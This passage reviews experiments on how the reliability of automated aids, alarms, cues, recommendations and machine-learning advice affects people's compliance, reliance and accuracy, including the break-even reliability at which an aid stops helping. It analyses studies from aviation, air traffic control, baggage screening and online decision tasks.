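### Testing whether the two effects are separate

Dixon and colleagues designed the gauge experiment to test this. In earlier flight simulations, people had encountered only two or three errors of the more common kind, too few to separate the effects. The students whose voice aid was imperfect encountered 32 such errors in the scored trials.

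| | No voice | Perfect voice | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' d' | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time when the voice announced a real failure | 0.91 s* | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Reported a failure after a true alarm | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Reported a failure after a false alarm | – | – | 35% | – |
| Reported no failure when the voice was rightly silent | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
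| Reported no failure when the voice missed one | – | – | – | 5% |

*Matching trials without the voice.

Misses did not reduce compliance. Students with the miss-prone voice aid accepted all its alarms and responded as fast as those with the perfect one. But false alarms slowed responses to true alarms so much that students took much longer than they did with no voice aid.

To measure reliance, the experimenters looked at steering errors early in each trial, before any failure or alarm. Students with the false-alarm voice did not need to watch the gauge during this time, so they should have steered as well as those with the perfect voice. Their average error was 243, compared with 182 for students with the miss-prone voice, but the difference was not significant. The 2006 report gives 98 for students with no voice and 131 for those with the perfect voice, yet describes the perfect voice as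 the better condition. Larger errors mean worse steering, so the report probably swapped the two figures. Either way, both groups with imperfect voices had larger errors than these two groups.

The false-alarm group also steered significantly worse than the perfect-voice group on trials when the voice stayed silent and nothing went wrong. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms had damaged reliance as well as compliance. They suggest three possible reasons:

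- The false-alarm voice sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, and the miss-prone voice on only 8, so it interrupted far more often.
- False alarms are easier to notice than misses, so they may lower trust in the aid as a whole.
- Students may have looked at the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm.

Dixon and colleagues doubt the third reason because these students responded slowly when an alarm came. But the permitted range was on the screen from the start of each trial, and an alarm followed nine times out of ten. Working out the range early was sensible preparation for checking the alarms, nearly half of which were false. The steering results can't distinguish this preparation from distrust of the voice when it was silent.

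Students who heard the false-alarm voice still reported 93 percent of real failures, about as many as an unbiased student would have caught without it, so their accuracy did not fall because they ignored real failures. Although they were slow to comply with the voice, they still did so too often. They got about 15 of the 80 trials wrong, and in 11 of those they accepted a false alarm.

Most errors with the miss-prone voice were also false reports. Students caught nearly all the failures it missed, but they reported a nonexistent failure on 18 percent of the trials when it was correctly silent, probably because they had come to expect failures when it said nothing. Students detected failures so well on their own that neither voice could improve their accuracy much, but either could lower it considerably.

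Wiczorek and colleagues tested the separation again with aids that made both kinds of error. Their 60 students saw a red cue ("threat") or a green one ("no threat") before every blurred image. After each trial they learned whether they had been right, which made both kinds of error equally visible. In two of the four groups, red cues were right 90 percent of the time, while green cues were right 75 percent of the time in one group and 95 percent in the other. In the remaining two groups, the figures for red and green were swapped. The researchers measured how far each colour shifted the students' criterion compared with trials without cues.

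How often green was right made no measurable difference to how students responded to red, but their response to green depended on how often red was right. When red was right 95 percent of the time, a green cue made students less ready to report a target. When red was right only 75 percent of the time, its errors led students to ignore green, even though green was right 90 percent of the time in both groups.

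Since both kinds of error were equally visible, this result counts against the idea that false alarms do more damage only because people notice them more. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may pay closer attention to alarms anyway, or may fear missing something more than raising a false alarm. Someone with that fear would stop relaxing when the aid was silent as soon as she had any reason to doubt it.

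The asymmetry does not always hold, since misses have sometimes slightly reduced compliance too. Researchers also disagree about the role of trust. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) describes compliance and reliance as separate but related forms of trust. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* reports that trust helped explain the effect of false alarms on compliance, but probably not the effect of misses on reliance. A user can check more after a miss because the job requires it, even if she trusts the aid as much as before.

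### Experiments in which false alarms did no extra harm

Other experiments don't support the gauge experiment's suggestion that designers should generally prefer misses to false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots steer with a joystick while watching a traffic display. A new aircraft appeared every 10 seconds, and the pilots had to click on any that would come within 3 miles of their own. They were helped by an alerting system that was right 75 percent of the time. One group of 12 pilots had a version that made equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and another 12 had a version that made four false alarms for every miss.

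The counts below are for a two-level alert and come from Colcombe's 2006 dissertation, *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids Into a Multi-Task Situations*, where the experiments first appeared. The pilots' results also include trials with a three-level alert.

| | Equal errors | Mostly false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 36 | 36 |
| Misses | 10 | 4 |
| False alarms | 10 | 16 |
| Correct rejections | 24 | 24 |
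| Alarms that were true | 78% | 69% |
| Silences that were correct | 71% | 86% |
| Pilots' d' | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Pilots' steering error | 274 | 245 |

Pilots whose alert made mostly false alarms did better on both tasks. The steering result fits the theory, because an alert that seldom misses lets its user look away from the traffic. With the two-level alert, these pilots also took 1.3 seconds longer to notice aircraft it missed, another sign that they relied on it more. But the cry-wolf effect was weak, since they responded about a second later when the steering was easy and no later overall.

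The improvement in detection is harder to explain. For an unbiased pilot, accuracy would rise from about 83 to 95 percent, although the alerts were almost equally sensitive (d' of 1.33 and 1.54). Wickens and Colcombe suggest that pilots who waited longer had an easier judgement because the other aircraft had come closer. But the delay was small and appeared only in some conditions, so it seems unlikely to account for such a large gain. They acknowledge that the gain remains largely unexplained. With only 12 pilots in each group, the second group may simply have been better at the task.

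Wickens and Colcombe call the first alert "miss-prone", but its errors were evenly divided between misses and false alarms. The experiment therefore shows that swapping some misses for false alarms can help. It does not show that an aid with only false alarms would be better than one with only misses. It also had no unaided group, so it is not known whether either alert was above or below the break-even point. Colcombe's abstract reports the opposite effect for steering, with more false alarms leading to larger errors. The detailed results in the dissertation contradict this, so the abstract is not good evidence that false alarms disrupt steering.

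The type of error an aid made had little effect in a baggage-screening experiment at Flinders University. In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, Bartlett and McCarley (2018) tested whether people prefer an aid whose bias matches their own. They used points to encourage participants to be liberal, conservative or neutral about reporting a target. Some participants worked alone, and others had an aid prone to either misses or false alarms. Bartlett's thesis gives the aid's reliability as 95 percent.

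Participants reported targets faster with the miss-prone aid, as one would expect if they trusted its alarms more. But false alarms showed no general disadvantage in accuracy or response times, and a matching bias made no difference. An aid that errs on one bag in 20 produces few false alarms for people to resent. Participants also had only the bags to attend to, so the alarms could not distract them from another task.

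Misses may have harmed the performance of professional air traffic controllers more than false alarms did. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, report that controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than without one. Performance fell significantly when the aid was imperfect, and it tended to be lower with misses than with false alarms. This difference was only marginally significant, so it is weak evidence that misses do more harm, but it does not support the view that false alarms do.

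Differences between the tasks could explain the conflicting results. In the gauge experiment, only 56 percent of the alarms from the false-alarm voice were true, and 50 percent of all trials had a failure, so an alarm gave the user almost no information. In the traffic experiment, 69 percent were true. Checking was also harder in the gauge experiment, where students had to combine two readings and compare the total with a changing range. The pilots in the traffic experiment could watch an aircraft approach a ring drawn 3 miles around their own, and the judgement became easier as they waited.

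The user's own ability matters too. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, gave people a very difficult search for military targets in a flight simulator, along with a second task. An aid that was only 60 percent reliable improved their performance, whereas voices with the same reliability worsened performance on the gauge. The formulas for joint performance predict this improvement when people do badly on their own. But when the aid was prone to false alarms, telling people to give priority to the search made performance worse, so paying more attention to an aid does not always remedy its errors. No experiment has varied the share of true alarms, the difficulty of checking and the user's skill separately, so their relative importance is unclear.

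Where a false alarm occurs can also matter. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested professional airport screeners with a system that put a red frame around possible explosives in X-ray images. For every screener, the system flagged 48 of 64 bombs and raised 32 false alarms, with an overall accuracy of 91 percent. The false alarms were all on harmless bags for one group, all on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image for another, and split evenly between the two types for a third.

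Screeners missed more knives when the system framed the wrong part of the bag. The frames seem to have drawn attention away from the real threat. All three versions of the system had the same hit rate, false alarm rate and positive predictive value for explosives, so none of these measures would have predicted the difference.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Designers often accept many false alarms because a missed collision or engine failure is far worse than a needless check. Overall accuracy counts both errors equally. To see how much this matters, suppose that each failure the students missed in the gauge experiment cost 50 times as much as a false report:

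total cost = 50 × missed failures + false reports.

The table shows estimated errors per 80 trials, based on the students' answers. The 2006 report gives only d' for students with no voice, so their estimates are based on the assumption that they were unbiased.

| | Missed failures | False reports | Trials right | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No voice | 2.6 | 2.6 | 93.5% | 133 |
| Perfect voice | 1.6 | 2.8 | 94.5% | 83 |
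| Prone to false alarms | 2.8 | 11.8 | 81.7% | 152 |
| Prone to misses | 1.6 | 7.2 | 89.0% | 87 |

The miss-prone voice lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points but reduced the total cost by about a third, so it was below the break-even point for accuracy and above it for cost. Each student caught one more failure on average, which reduced the cost by far more than the extra false reports added. The false-alarm voice did worse on both measures. It sounded an alarm for every failure, but the students still missed about as many as they would have alone.

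The saving depends on a difference of one failure per student in small groups, so it illustrates the arithmetic and is not a finding about miss-prone aids. It also comes mainly from students lowering their criterion for reporting a failure when they had the miss-prone voice, which they could have done without help. An unaided student with the same d' of 3.03 who lowered her criterion until she caught 96 percent of failures would make about 4 false reports, for a total cost of 84, slightly less than with the voice. A fair test of an aid should therefore compare aided people with unaided people who know the cost of each error and have adjusted their criterion to it.

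The result also depends on how common failures are, and they occurred on half of these trials. Even when a miss costs 50 times as much as a false report, the miss-prone voice would save money only if failures occurred on more than about 8 percent of trials, assuming students made errors at the same rates when failures were rarer. In 1,000 trials with a failure rate of 1 percent, students without the voice would miss about 0.65 failures and make 64 false reports, at a total cost of 97. With the voice, they would miss 0.4 failures and make 178 false reports, at a total cost of 198.

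### False alerts in air traffic control

Conflicts and failures are far more frequent in laboratory experiments than in most real work, and Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending the experimental results to systems where such events are very rare. In those systems, false alarms may greatly outnumber true ones, and the cry-wolf effect could be much stronger. Field data can show whether this happens to people who work with such alerts every day.

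In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed records of 495 alerts that warned controllers of a possible conflict between two aircraft. Overall, 45 percent were false, and the share ranged from 28 to 58 percent. They also looked at whether and how quickly controllers changed an aircraft's path after each alert.

Controllers left more alerts unanswered at centres where more of the alerts were false. But the records did not show them ignoring true alerts more often or responding to them later, so the extra unanswered alerts seem to have been mostly false. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, a conference paper on the work, compares five facilities and reports that those with higher false alert rates did not have more cases in which aircraft came too close together.

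Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. They were already watching the traffic and using the alert as a backup, so they could usually judge an alert from what they knew. A pilot who has stopped watching a gauge and depends on an alarm to return her attention to it is in a different position. Controllers depended on the alerts more when a conflict was hard to visualise, but they complied with them less then.

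A comparison of five facilities can't rule out a modest cry-wolf effect, particularly since the facilities may have differed in traffic, staffing and training. A low response rate doesn't prove such an effect either. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, but many of those alerts were very brief, and a controller who has already dealt with a conflict doesn't need to respond.

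Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alert software did not need substantial changes to reduce false alerts, though it could help more with conflicts that are hard to visualise. Their records show that nearly half of an aid's alarms can be false without any visible loss of response to the true ones, at least when its users are experts who keep watching the traffic themselves. The records do not show whether controllers were better off with the alerts, because every centre had them.

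## Cues, alarms and recommendations

An alarm signals that something has happened, but the user must still find it and decide what to do. A cue shows where to look, for example by circling part of an image. A recommendation proposes an action, such as turning an aircraft left. Equally reliable aids of different kinds can differ in how much work they save when they are right and in how easily a user can tell when they are wrong.

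A wrong cue often wastes little time, because the user looks at the circled spot, finds nothing there and carries on searching. To check a recommendation, she may have to solve the whole problem herself, which takes at least as long as working without the aid. If she follows it without checking, she will be right only as often as the aid is. A cue might therefore help at a level of reliability at which a recommendation would do harm.

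### How often a cue can be wrong

In a standard model of visual search, people inspect objects one at a time until they recognise the target. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, write the average search time as

search time = a + T × n / 2,

where n is the number of other objects, T is the time it takes to inspect one, and a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. The division by 2 is there because people find the target, on average, about halfway through.

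The model also shows how reliable a cue must be to save time. Suppose a cue points to one object and is right with probability r. The user inspects that object first, and searches the others only if the cue was wrong:

search time with the cue = a + T + (1 − r) × T × n / 2.

This is shorter than the unaided time whenever r is greater than 2 / n. In a room with 48 other objects, the cue has to be right only about one time in 24, or 4 percent.

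Other aids flag many objects at once. If the user inspects the flagged objects first and then the rest, the average number of non-targets she looks at before reaching the target falls from n / 2 to

n / 2 × (1 − hit rate + false alarm rate).

Any aid that flags targets more often than non-targets therefore shortens the search, even if most of its flags are false. St. John and Manes (2002) tested two aids. The weaker one had a hit rate of 75 percent and a false alarm rate of 25 percent, and fewer than a quarter of its flags were true. By this formula, it would still halve the search, and the better aid, with rates of 95 and 5 percent, would shorten it by 90 percent.

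The measured benefits are in the same order. People improved by between one and two standard deviations with the weaker aid and by about six with the better one, whose results strongly influenced Rein and colleagues' fitted line. Galster and colleagues (2001) also gave people an automated cue in a visual search task. The cue was right only 67 percent of the time, but people did better with it by 2.89 and 3.23 standard deviations. Both experiments contradict the idea that every aid near or below 70 percent reliability is useless.

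But the model generously assumes that the user always recognises the target when she looks at it, can stop as soon as she finds it, and needs no time to read the cue. If she has to be sure she has missed nothing, she must inspect every object anyway, and the cue changes only the order of inspection.

### Searches in which cues helped less

Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, looked for the break-even point directly. They asked 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in pictures of grassland. Participants did this first without help, then with six systems that placed an icon above suspected tanks and were right 25, 40, 55, 70, 85 or 100 percent of the time. When the systems erred, they left tanks unmarked for some participants, while for the others they marked every tank but also put icons above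 houses.

Systems that only missed tanks never made people less accurate than they had been alone, even at 25 percent reliability. Systems that marked houses led people to overlook more tanks than they had without icons, even when the systems made fairly few errors, and the increase was largest for distant tanks. Monfort and colleagues concluded that the required reliability is "far from being a single fixed threshold", because it varied with the type of error, the distance and the outcome they measured.

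In the version that falsely marked houses, a quarter of the icons marked real tanks at 25 percent reliability. That is about the same share of true flags as with St. John and Manes's weaker aid, which helped a great deal. Part of the difference in results may come from how Monfort and colleagues built their scenes. Each set had 36 places for a tank or a falsely marked house, so the number of real tanks fell from 36 with the perfect system to 9 with the worst one. People tend to miss targets more often when targets are rare. Participants also spent less time on scenes with many false icons, which Monfort and colleagues took as a sign of giving up, but these scenes had fewer tanks to click on. Rarity is a less convincing explanation for losses at high reliability, since the set used with the 85 percent system still had 30 tanks.

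Cues did not measurably help trained military personnel search sonar images of the sea floor for objects that resembled real threats. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested 36 of them in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*. Each set of images contained five objects of the main type. In some sessions, dashed circles marked possible threats that the software had detected, and the operator had to accept or reject each circle.

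When rested, operators found 79.4 percent of the main targets with the circles and 78.7 percent without them. Their false alarm rates were also similar, at 82.1 and 80.2 percent. Sessions took 103 minutes on average with the circles and 89 without, though the evidence for a real difference was weak. The software sometimes missed threats, so operators still had to search all the images as well as check the circles. They accepted 78 percent of the correct circles, about the same as the share of targets they found unaided. Their main difficulty may have been recognising threats, which the circles don't help with.

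The scoring was slightly stricter in the aided sessions, because an operator who identified a target but rejected its circle got no credit. The software's hit and false alarm rates are secret, so the result can't be compared with any threshold. Smith and colleagues also kept the operators awake for more than 24 hours. With the circles, the operators found about as many targets when tired as when rested. But there were no night sessions without circles, so it is unclear whether the cues protected them from the effects of fatigue or whether fatigue would not have affected their performance anyway.

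### When the cue points to the wrong object

Warden and colleagues compared three cues in a search task. They put 48 objects, each built from five coloured toy blocks, around a room. Students wearing an augmented reality headset studied a picture of one object for five seconds and then tried to find it. The headset showed an arrow pointing towards the target, showed its position on a small map, or kept its picture in view. Students also searched without a cue. The cues were always right for half of the 56 students and wrong on 17 percent of trials for the rest. When a cue was wrong, the target was missing from the room and the cue indicated a similar object. Students were then supposed to select a plain blue block, which meant "not present".

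The arrow shortened the search by about 10 seconds, and the map also shortened it. The picture lengthened it, probably because students still had to search the room and kept comparing objects with the picture. Students were right on about 65 percent of trials without a cue, and every cue, including the imperfect ones, improved their accuracy.

| | Arrow | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the cue was right | 89% | 80% |
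| Right when the cue was wrong | 13% | 43% |
| Right overall with the 83 percent reliable cue | 76% | 74% |

The overall figures follow from the other two rows. When the arrow was wrong, students nearly always chose the object it pointed to, and results with the map were almost identical. Students could look at the object quickly but could not easily confirm that it was the right one, because they had to compare it with their memory of a picture they had seen several seconds earlier. With the picture still in view, they could make the comparison directly. Students responded more slowly when a cue was wrong, so they probably had some doubts, even if they seldom acted on them.

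Warden and colleagues connect this with the "lumberjack" principle in human factors research, the principle that the aids that help most when they are right also do the most damage when they are wrong. They describe a similar result from Yeh and Wickens (2001), in which soldiers searched for targets with an 85 percent reliable cue, shown either on a hand-held display or as an arrow in a headset. The arrow helped more when it was correct and did more harm when it pointed to a non-target. Soldiers with the headset cue also noticed fewer of the important threats that it did not mark.

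The sonar operators were much better at rejecting wrong cues, accepting only 27 percent of them when rested. They were trained, had up to three hours for each session, and could enlarge and measure objects. So how much harm a wrong cue does seems to depend on whether users can check what it points to, as well as on how quickly they can look.

### Recommended actions

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, compared four aids for choosing quickly which friendly unit should engage which enemy unit. Eighteen people took part. One aid organised the relevant information and left the choice to them, while the other three supported the choice itself. The aids were 60 or 80 percent reliable.

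Reliable help of either kind made decisions faster. At 80 percent reliability, an error by the aid reduced accuracy more when it supported the decision than when it supplied information. At 60 percent, errors harmed performance with both kinds. People presumably checked the more reliable recommendations less often and so caught fewer of the wrong ones. The two kinds of help thus differed more clearly well above the supposed 70 percent threshold than below it, which would be unexpected if they differed mainly in their break-even points.

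*Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues, 2012) describes a larger experiment with the same task and gives separate results for correct and wrong advice. The participants were 100 young adults selected for carrying particular variants of a gene that affects dopamine levels in the brain. They had 10 seconds to decide which enemy unit was most dangerous and which artillery unit should engage it. They could follow the aid's recommendation, ignore it, or click a button to see the distances it was based on before deciding.

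Participants were right 83 percent of the time on their own, 94 percent with an aid that never erred and 89 percent with an aid that was right 80 percent of the time. The imperfect aid improved their accuracy by more than five percentage points even though it was slightly less accurate than they were alone. With that aid, they were right on 91 percent of trials when the advice was correct and 81 percent when it was wrong. A wrong recommendation therefore left them only about two points below their unaided average, whereas a wrong arrow in the headset nearly always made the search fail.

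The average combines two genetic groups. When the advice was wrong, one group was right on 86.5 percent of trials and the other on 75.4 percent, although both did about equally well on their own. The more accurate group also checked wrong advice more than twice as often. Parasuraman and colleagues say that larger samples must confirm the link with the gene, but the connection between checking and accuracy matters here whatever its cause. Recommendations were supposed to be dangerous because they are hard to check, but checking these took a single click.

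Recommendations also helped in simulated air traffic control. In *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* (2016), Trapsilawati and colleagues tested an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft and proposed ways to resolve them. Twelve participants handled medium traffic and another 12 handled heavy traffic. Each worked without the aid, with a reliable version, and with two unreliable versions, which differed in how much time was left before a secondary conflict.

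The aid improved performance and reduced workload at both traffic levels, even when it was imperfect. Participants trusted the unreliable versions less but depended on them just as much, and their performance did not suffer. They were as aware of the traffic with the aid as without it. Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) later found that conflict advice and a display of the aircraft's vertical positions helped both novices and professional controllers, even when the advice was imperfect.

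The 2016 paper recommends such aids as long as their reliability stays above "the threshold of assistance". In its experiment, the imperfect versions were reliable enough to help the participants, but the results don't show where the threshold was. By contrast, professional controllers in Rovira and Parasuraman's experiment did no better with a 67 percent reliable aid for detecting conflicts than with none. This is the opposite of what one might expect if recommendations always had to be more reliable than aids that only draw attention to a problem. But the experiments differed in their users, tasks and aids, so comparing them can't show whether recommendations always need higher reliability.

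### Do different kinds of help have different break-even points?

Results on correct and wrong trials allow a rough estimate of the break-even point. If people responded to correct and wrong advice in the same way at every reliability, their accuracy would equal their unaided accuracy when

reliability = (accuracy alone − accuracy when the aid is wrong) / (accuracy when it is right − accuracy when it is wrong).

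| | Arrow in headset | Picture in headset | Recommended engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 65% | 65% | 83% |
| Accuracy when the aid is right | 89% | 80% | 91% |
| Accuracy when the aid is wrong | 13% | 43% | 81% |
| Estimated break-even reliability | 68% | 59% | 23% |

These estimates are the opposite of what the simple argument about cues and recommendations predicts. The arrow, the purest example of a cue, needs the highest reliability, and the recommendation needs the lowest. However, the 23 percent figure is very fragile because participants in the command task always worked alone first, so some of their later improvement may have come from practice. If practice had raised their unaided accuracy from 83 to 88 percent, the estimate would be 72 percent.

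The comparison between the arrow and the picture is safer, because the same students used both and Warden and colleagues varied the order. If the results are taken at face value, the arrow would give better accuracy than the picture only if the cues were right more than about 77 percent of the time. But each student saw only two wrong cues of each kind, and people would probably follow a cue less readily if it erred more often.

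The arrow and the picture rank differently on speed than on accuracy. The arrow saved a lot of time at 83 percent reliability, and the search model predicts that it would still save time at much lower reliability. The picture slowed students down, and making it perfectly reliable did not measurably change that. It therefore seems to have no break-even point for speed in this task, although it needs less reliability than the arrow to break even on accuracy.

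The evidence that kinds of help differ in how much harm their errors do is fairly strong, since Warden and colleagues and Rovira and colleagues each found this difference within a single experiment. The evidence for different break-even points is weaker. It suggests that the ease of checking and the choice between speed and accuracy matter more than whether an aid offers a cue or a recommendation. None of these experiments tested the break-even points directly, which would require giving people cues and recommendations for the same task at several reliabilities, some low enough to do harm, and comparing each with working alone.

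## Experiments that vary the accuracy of machine learning systems

Experimenters can vary what they tell users about an aid's accuracy, how often the aid is right while users work with it, or whether it is right on a particular case. For example, a company may say that its software is right 90 percent of the time, a user may find it right on 14 of her first 20 cases, and its advice on the next case may be wrong. That advice can directly correct or spoil her decision, while the stated accuracy and her experience affect the decision only by changing how readily she follows the advice.

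Early experiments on machine learning mostly measured people's readiness to rely on a system, usually described as trust. Later experiments more often measured whether people's decisions improved, which a break-even point depends on.

### Stated and experienced accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports experiments in which nearly 3,800 online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. For each of 40 cases, participants gave an answer, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. In the largest experiment, the researchers told participants that the model was right 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent of the time, or told them nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same predictions, 80 percent of which were right. Halfway through, participants saw their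 own accuracy so far and the model's.

Before that screen, participants switched to the model's answer more often when its stated accuracy was 90 or 95 percent than when it was lower or missing, although the advice was identical. Stated accuracy explained about 6 percent of the variation in switching before the screen and 1 percent after it.

In another experiment, the model was right on 55, 80 or 100 percent of the first 20 cases, and all participants then saw the same predictions for the next 20. Participants whose model had been right more often followed it more, regardless of its stated accuracy. Twenty cases give only a rough estimate of an aid's accuracy, since an aid that is right 80 percent of the time has about a 1 in 11 chance of being right on 13 or fewer of them.

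Participants seemed to compare the model's score with their own and, with one exception, to follow the model more if it had scored higher. When the researchers had promised 90 percent accuracy and the model was only 55 percent accurate, participants who had scored below 55 percent did not follow it more.

Yin and colleagues analysed how often people followed the model, which doesn't show whether it helped them. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, show that people who follow an AI equally often can differ widely in accuracy. Suppose an AI is right on two thirds of cases and its user follows it on two thirds of cases. She is right every time if she rejects only the wrong recommendations, but only a third of the time if she follows all the wrong ones and rejects half of the correct ones.

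*Do I Trust a Machine?* (Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, 2018) appears to support a threshold near 70 percent. In the study, 22 people decided whether to pass or examine drinking glasses on a simulated production line, using warning lights that were right 70, 80, 90 or 100 percent of the time. After 30 decisions with each light, people followed the 70 percent light significantly less than the perfect one, but there was no significant difference between the perfect light and the 80 or 90 percent lights. Yu and colleagues concluded that the lowest acceptable accuracy was between 70 and 80 percent.

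But this is a threshold for trust. Participants could not see the glass until they had decided, so without a light they could only guess. Any light that was right more than half the time was therefore worth following. Most evidently understood this, since on average they followed even the 70 percent light about nine times out of ten. A group of eight participants showed no significant drop.

### Accuracy that varies by chance

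In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) measured decisions with and without an AI. They gave 300 online workers short descriptions of people. Half the workers judged whether each person had a high income, and the other half judged whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. A third of the participants worked alone, a third saw an AI's prediction and a third saw the prediction with an explanation.

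Each participant got 50 randomly drawn cases, so the AI happened to be more accurate for some than for others. On average, it was right on 84 percent of the income cases and 69 percent of the reoffending cases, with standard deviations between participants of about 4 and 5 percentage points, respectively. When the AI was one percentage point more accurate, its users were about 0.7 points more accurate. Explanations made no significant difference.

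The AI significantly improved judgements of income but not of reoffending. People judging reoffending without the AI were right 63.7 percent of the time. The test statistics imply that people with the AI were right about 61 percent of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For income, accuracy works out at about 64 percent without the AI and 72 percent with it.

The break-even point is the AI accuracy at which the line for aided users crosses the accuracy of unaided users, so the upward slope alone is not enough to locate it. If unaided accuracy were the same for every set of cases, a slope of 0.7 would put the crossing at an AI accuracy of about 73 percent for reoffending and 72 percent for income, which looks like good support for the 70 percent figure.

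However, a participant who drew easy cases probably had a more accurate AI and an easier task, and would have done better even without help. If unaided accuracy rose by 0.3 points for each point of AI accuracy, for example, the two crossings would be at 76 and 63 percent. The participants who worked alone also had randomly drawn cases, so their results could have been used to estimate how steeply unaided accuracy rises with AI accuracy. Alufaisan and colleagues left these participants out of this analysis because they had never seen the AI's predictions.

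### Confidence ratings that separate right from wrong

An aid that is wrong a third of the time does little damage if its users can tell which answers are wrong. One way to help them is to show how confident the aid is in each answer. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, added confidence ratings to the earlier design to study their effect on trust. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, varied how informative the ratings were and measured the effect on decisions.

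In one experiment, 110 online participants watched three-second animations of dots in four colours and judged which colour was the most common. They answered, rated their confidence, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their answer. They learned the correct answer after each of 100 trials. Each participant worked with one of five AIs. Four were right 66 percent of the time, and the fifth was right 55 percent of the time, about as often as the participants' own first answers.

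The researchers measured the quality of the confidence ratings by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer from the AI had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 0.5 the ratings are useless, and at 1 they separate correct from wrong answers perfectly.

Li and Steyvers also derived how well an ideal user would do. She takes the AI's answer whenever its confidence implies that it is more likely to be right than she is. If she is right with probability h on every case and the AI is right with probability a, her final accuracy is

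h × [a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + s)] + a × [1 − Φ(r)],

where r = (logit h − logit a) / s − s / 2.

Here s is the gap between the AI's average confidence when it is right and when it is wrong, measured in standard deviations on the logit scale. Logit p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into the proportion of the normal curve below it. The first part of the formula covers cases where the user keeps her own answer, and the second covers cases where she takes the AI's. The last column of the table applies the formula to a user who is right 55 percent of the time without the AI.

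| AI right | Quality of its confidence ratings | First answers right | Final answers right | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

Participants slightly outperformed the "ideal" user in two rows, partly because the calculation assumes that this user is equally unsure on every case, whereas real participants had some idea which of their answers were guesses.

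With the AI's accuracy fixed at 66 percent, the gain ranged from 10 to 25 percentage points depending on its confidence ratings. The 55 percent accurate AI with excellent ratings led to significantly better decisions than three of the four more accurate AIs. A threshold based on accuracy alone cannot explain this result. In the formula for accepting and rejecting advice, informative ratings let users accept more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice, which lowers the accuracy the aid needs. By Li and Steyvers's formula, an AI with excellent ratings would raise the ideal user's accuracy from 55 to 66 percent even if it were right only 30 percent of the time.

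Real systems seldom have such good ratings, and Li and Steyvers found that the quality of the ratings varies widely between language models. The experiment also had no separate unaided group. People who know that advice is coming may put less effort into their first answers, so the experiment could overstate the gain. Reduced effort would not explain why the gain depended so strongly on the ratings.

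### Help from a weaker AI

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested an AI on the cases where it did worse than its users. Online raters, who could search the web, checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. The AI, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for fact-checking, was right on 87.7 percent of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1 percent for individual raters. But it was right on only 60.5 percent of the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or lower.

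In a second round, one group of raters worked alone and nine groups each saw a different kind of AI output. On the 280 difficult sentences, raters working alone were right 67.3 percent of the time. (One caption gives 69.3 percent, but the separate results for sentences the AI got right and wrong fit the lower figure.) The AI was less accurate than these raters and so also below the 70 percent threshold.

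The table shows accuracy on those sentences. Figures marked "about" are calculated from other results in the paper, and "better" and "worse" mean significantly more or less accurate than raters working alone.

| What raters saw | Right overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
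| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotes and reasoning, with or without confidence | About 69–71% | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict only | About 69–71% | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | About 68% | Better | Worse |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence | About 69–71% | 84% | Worse |
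| Two opposing arguments | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

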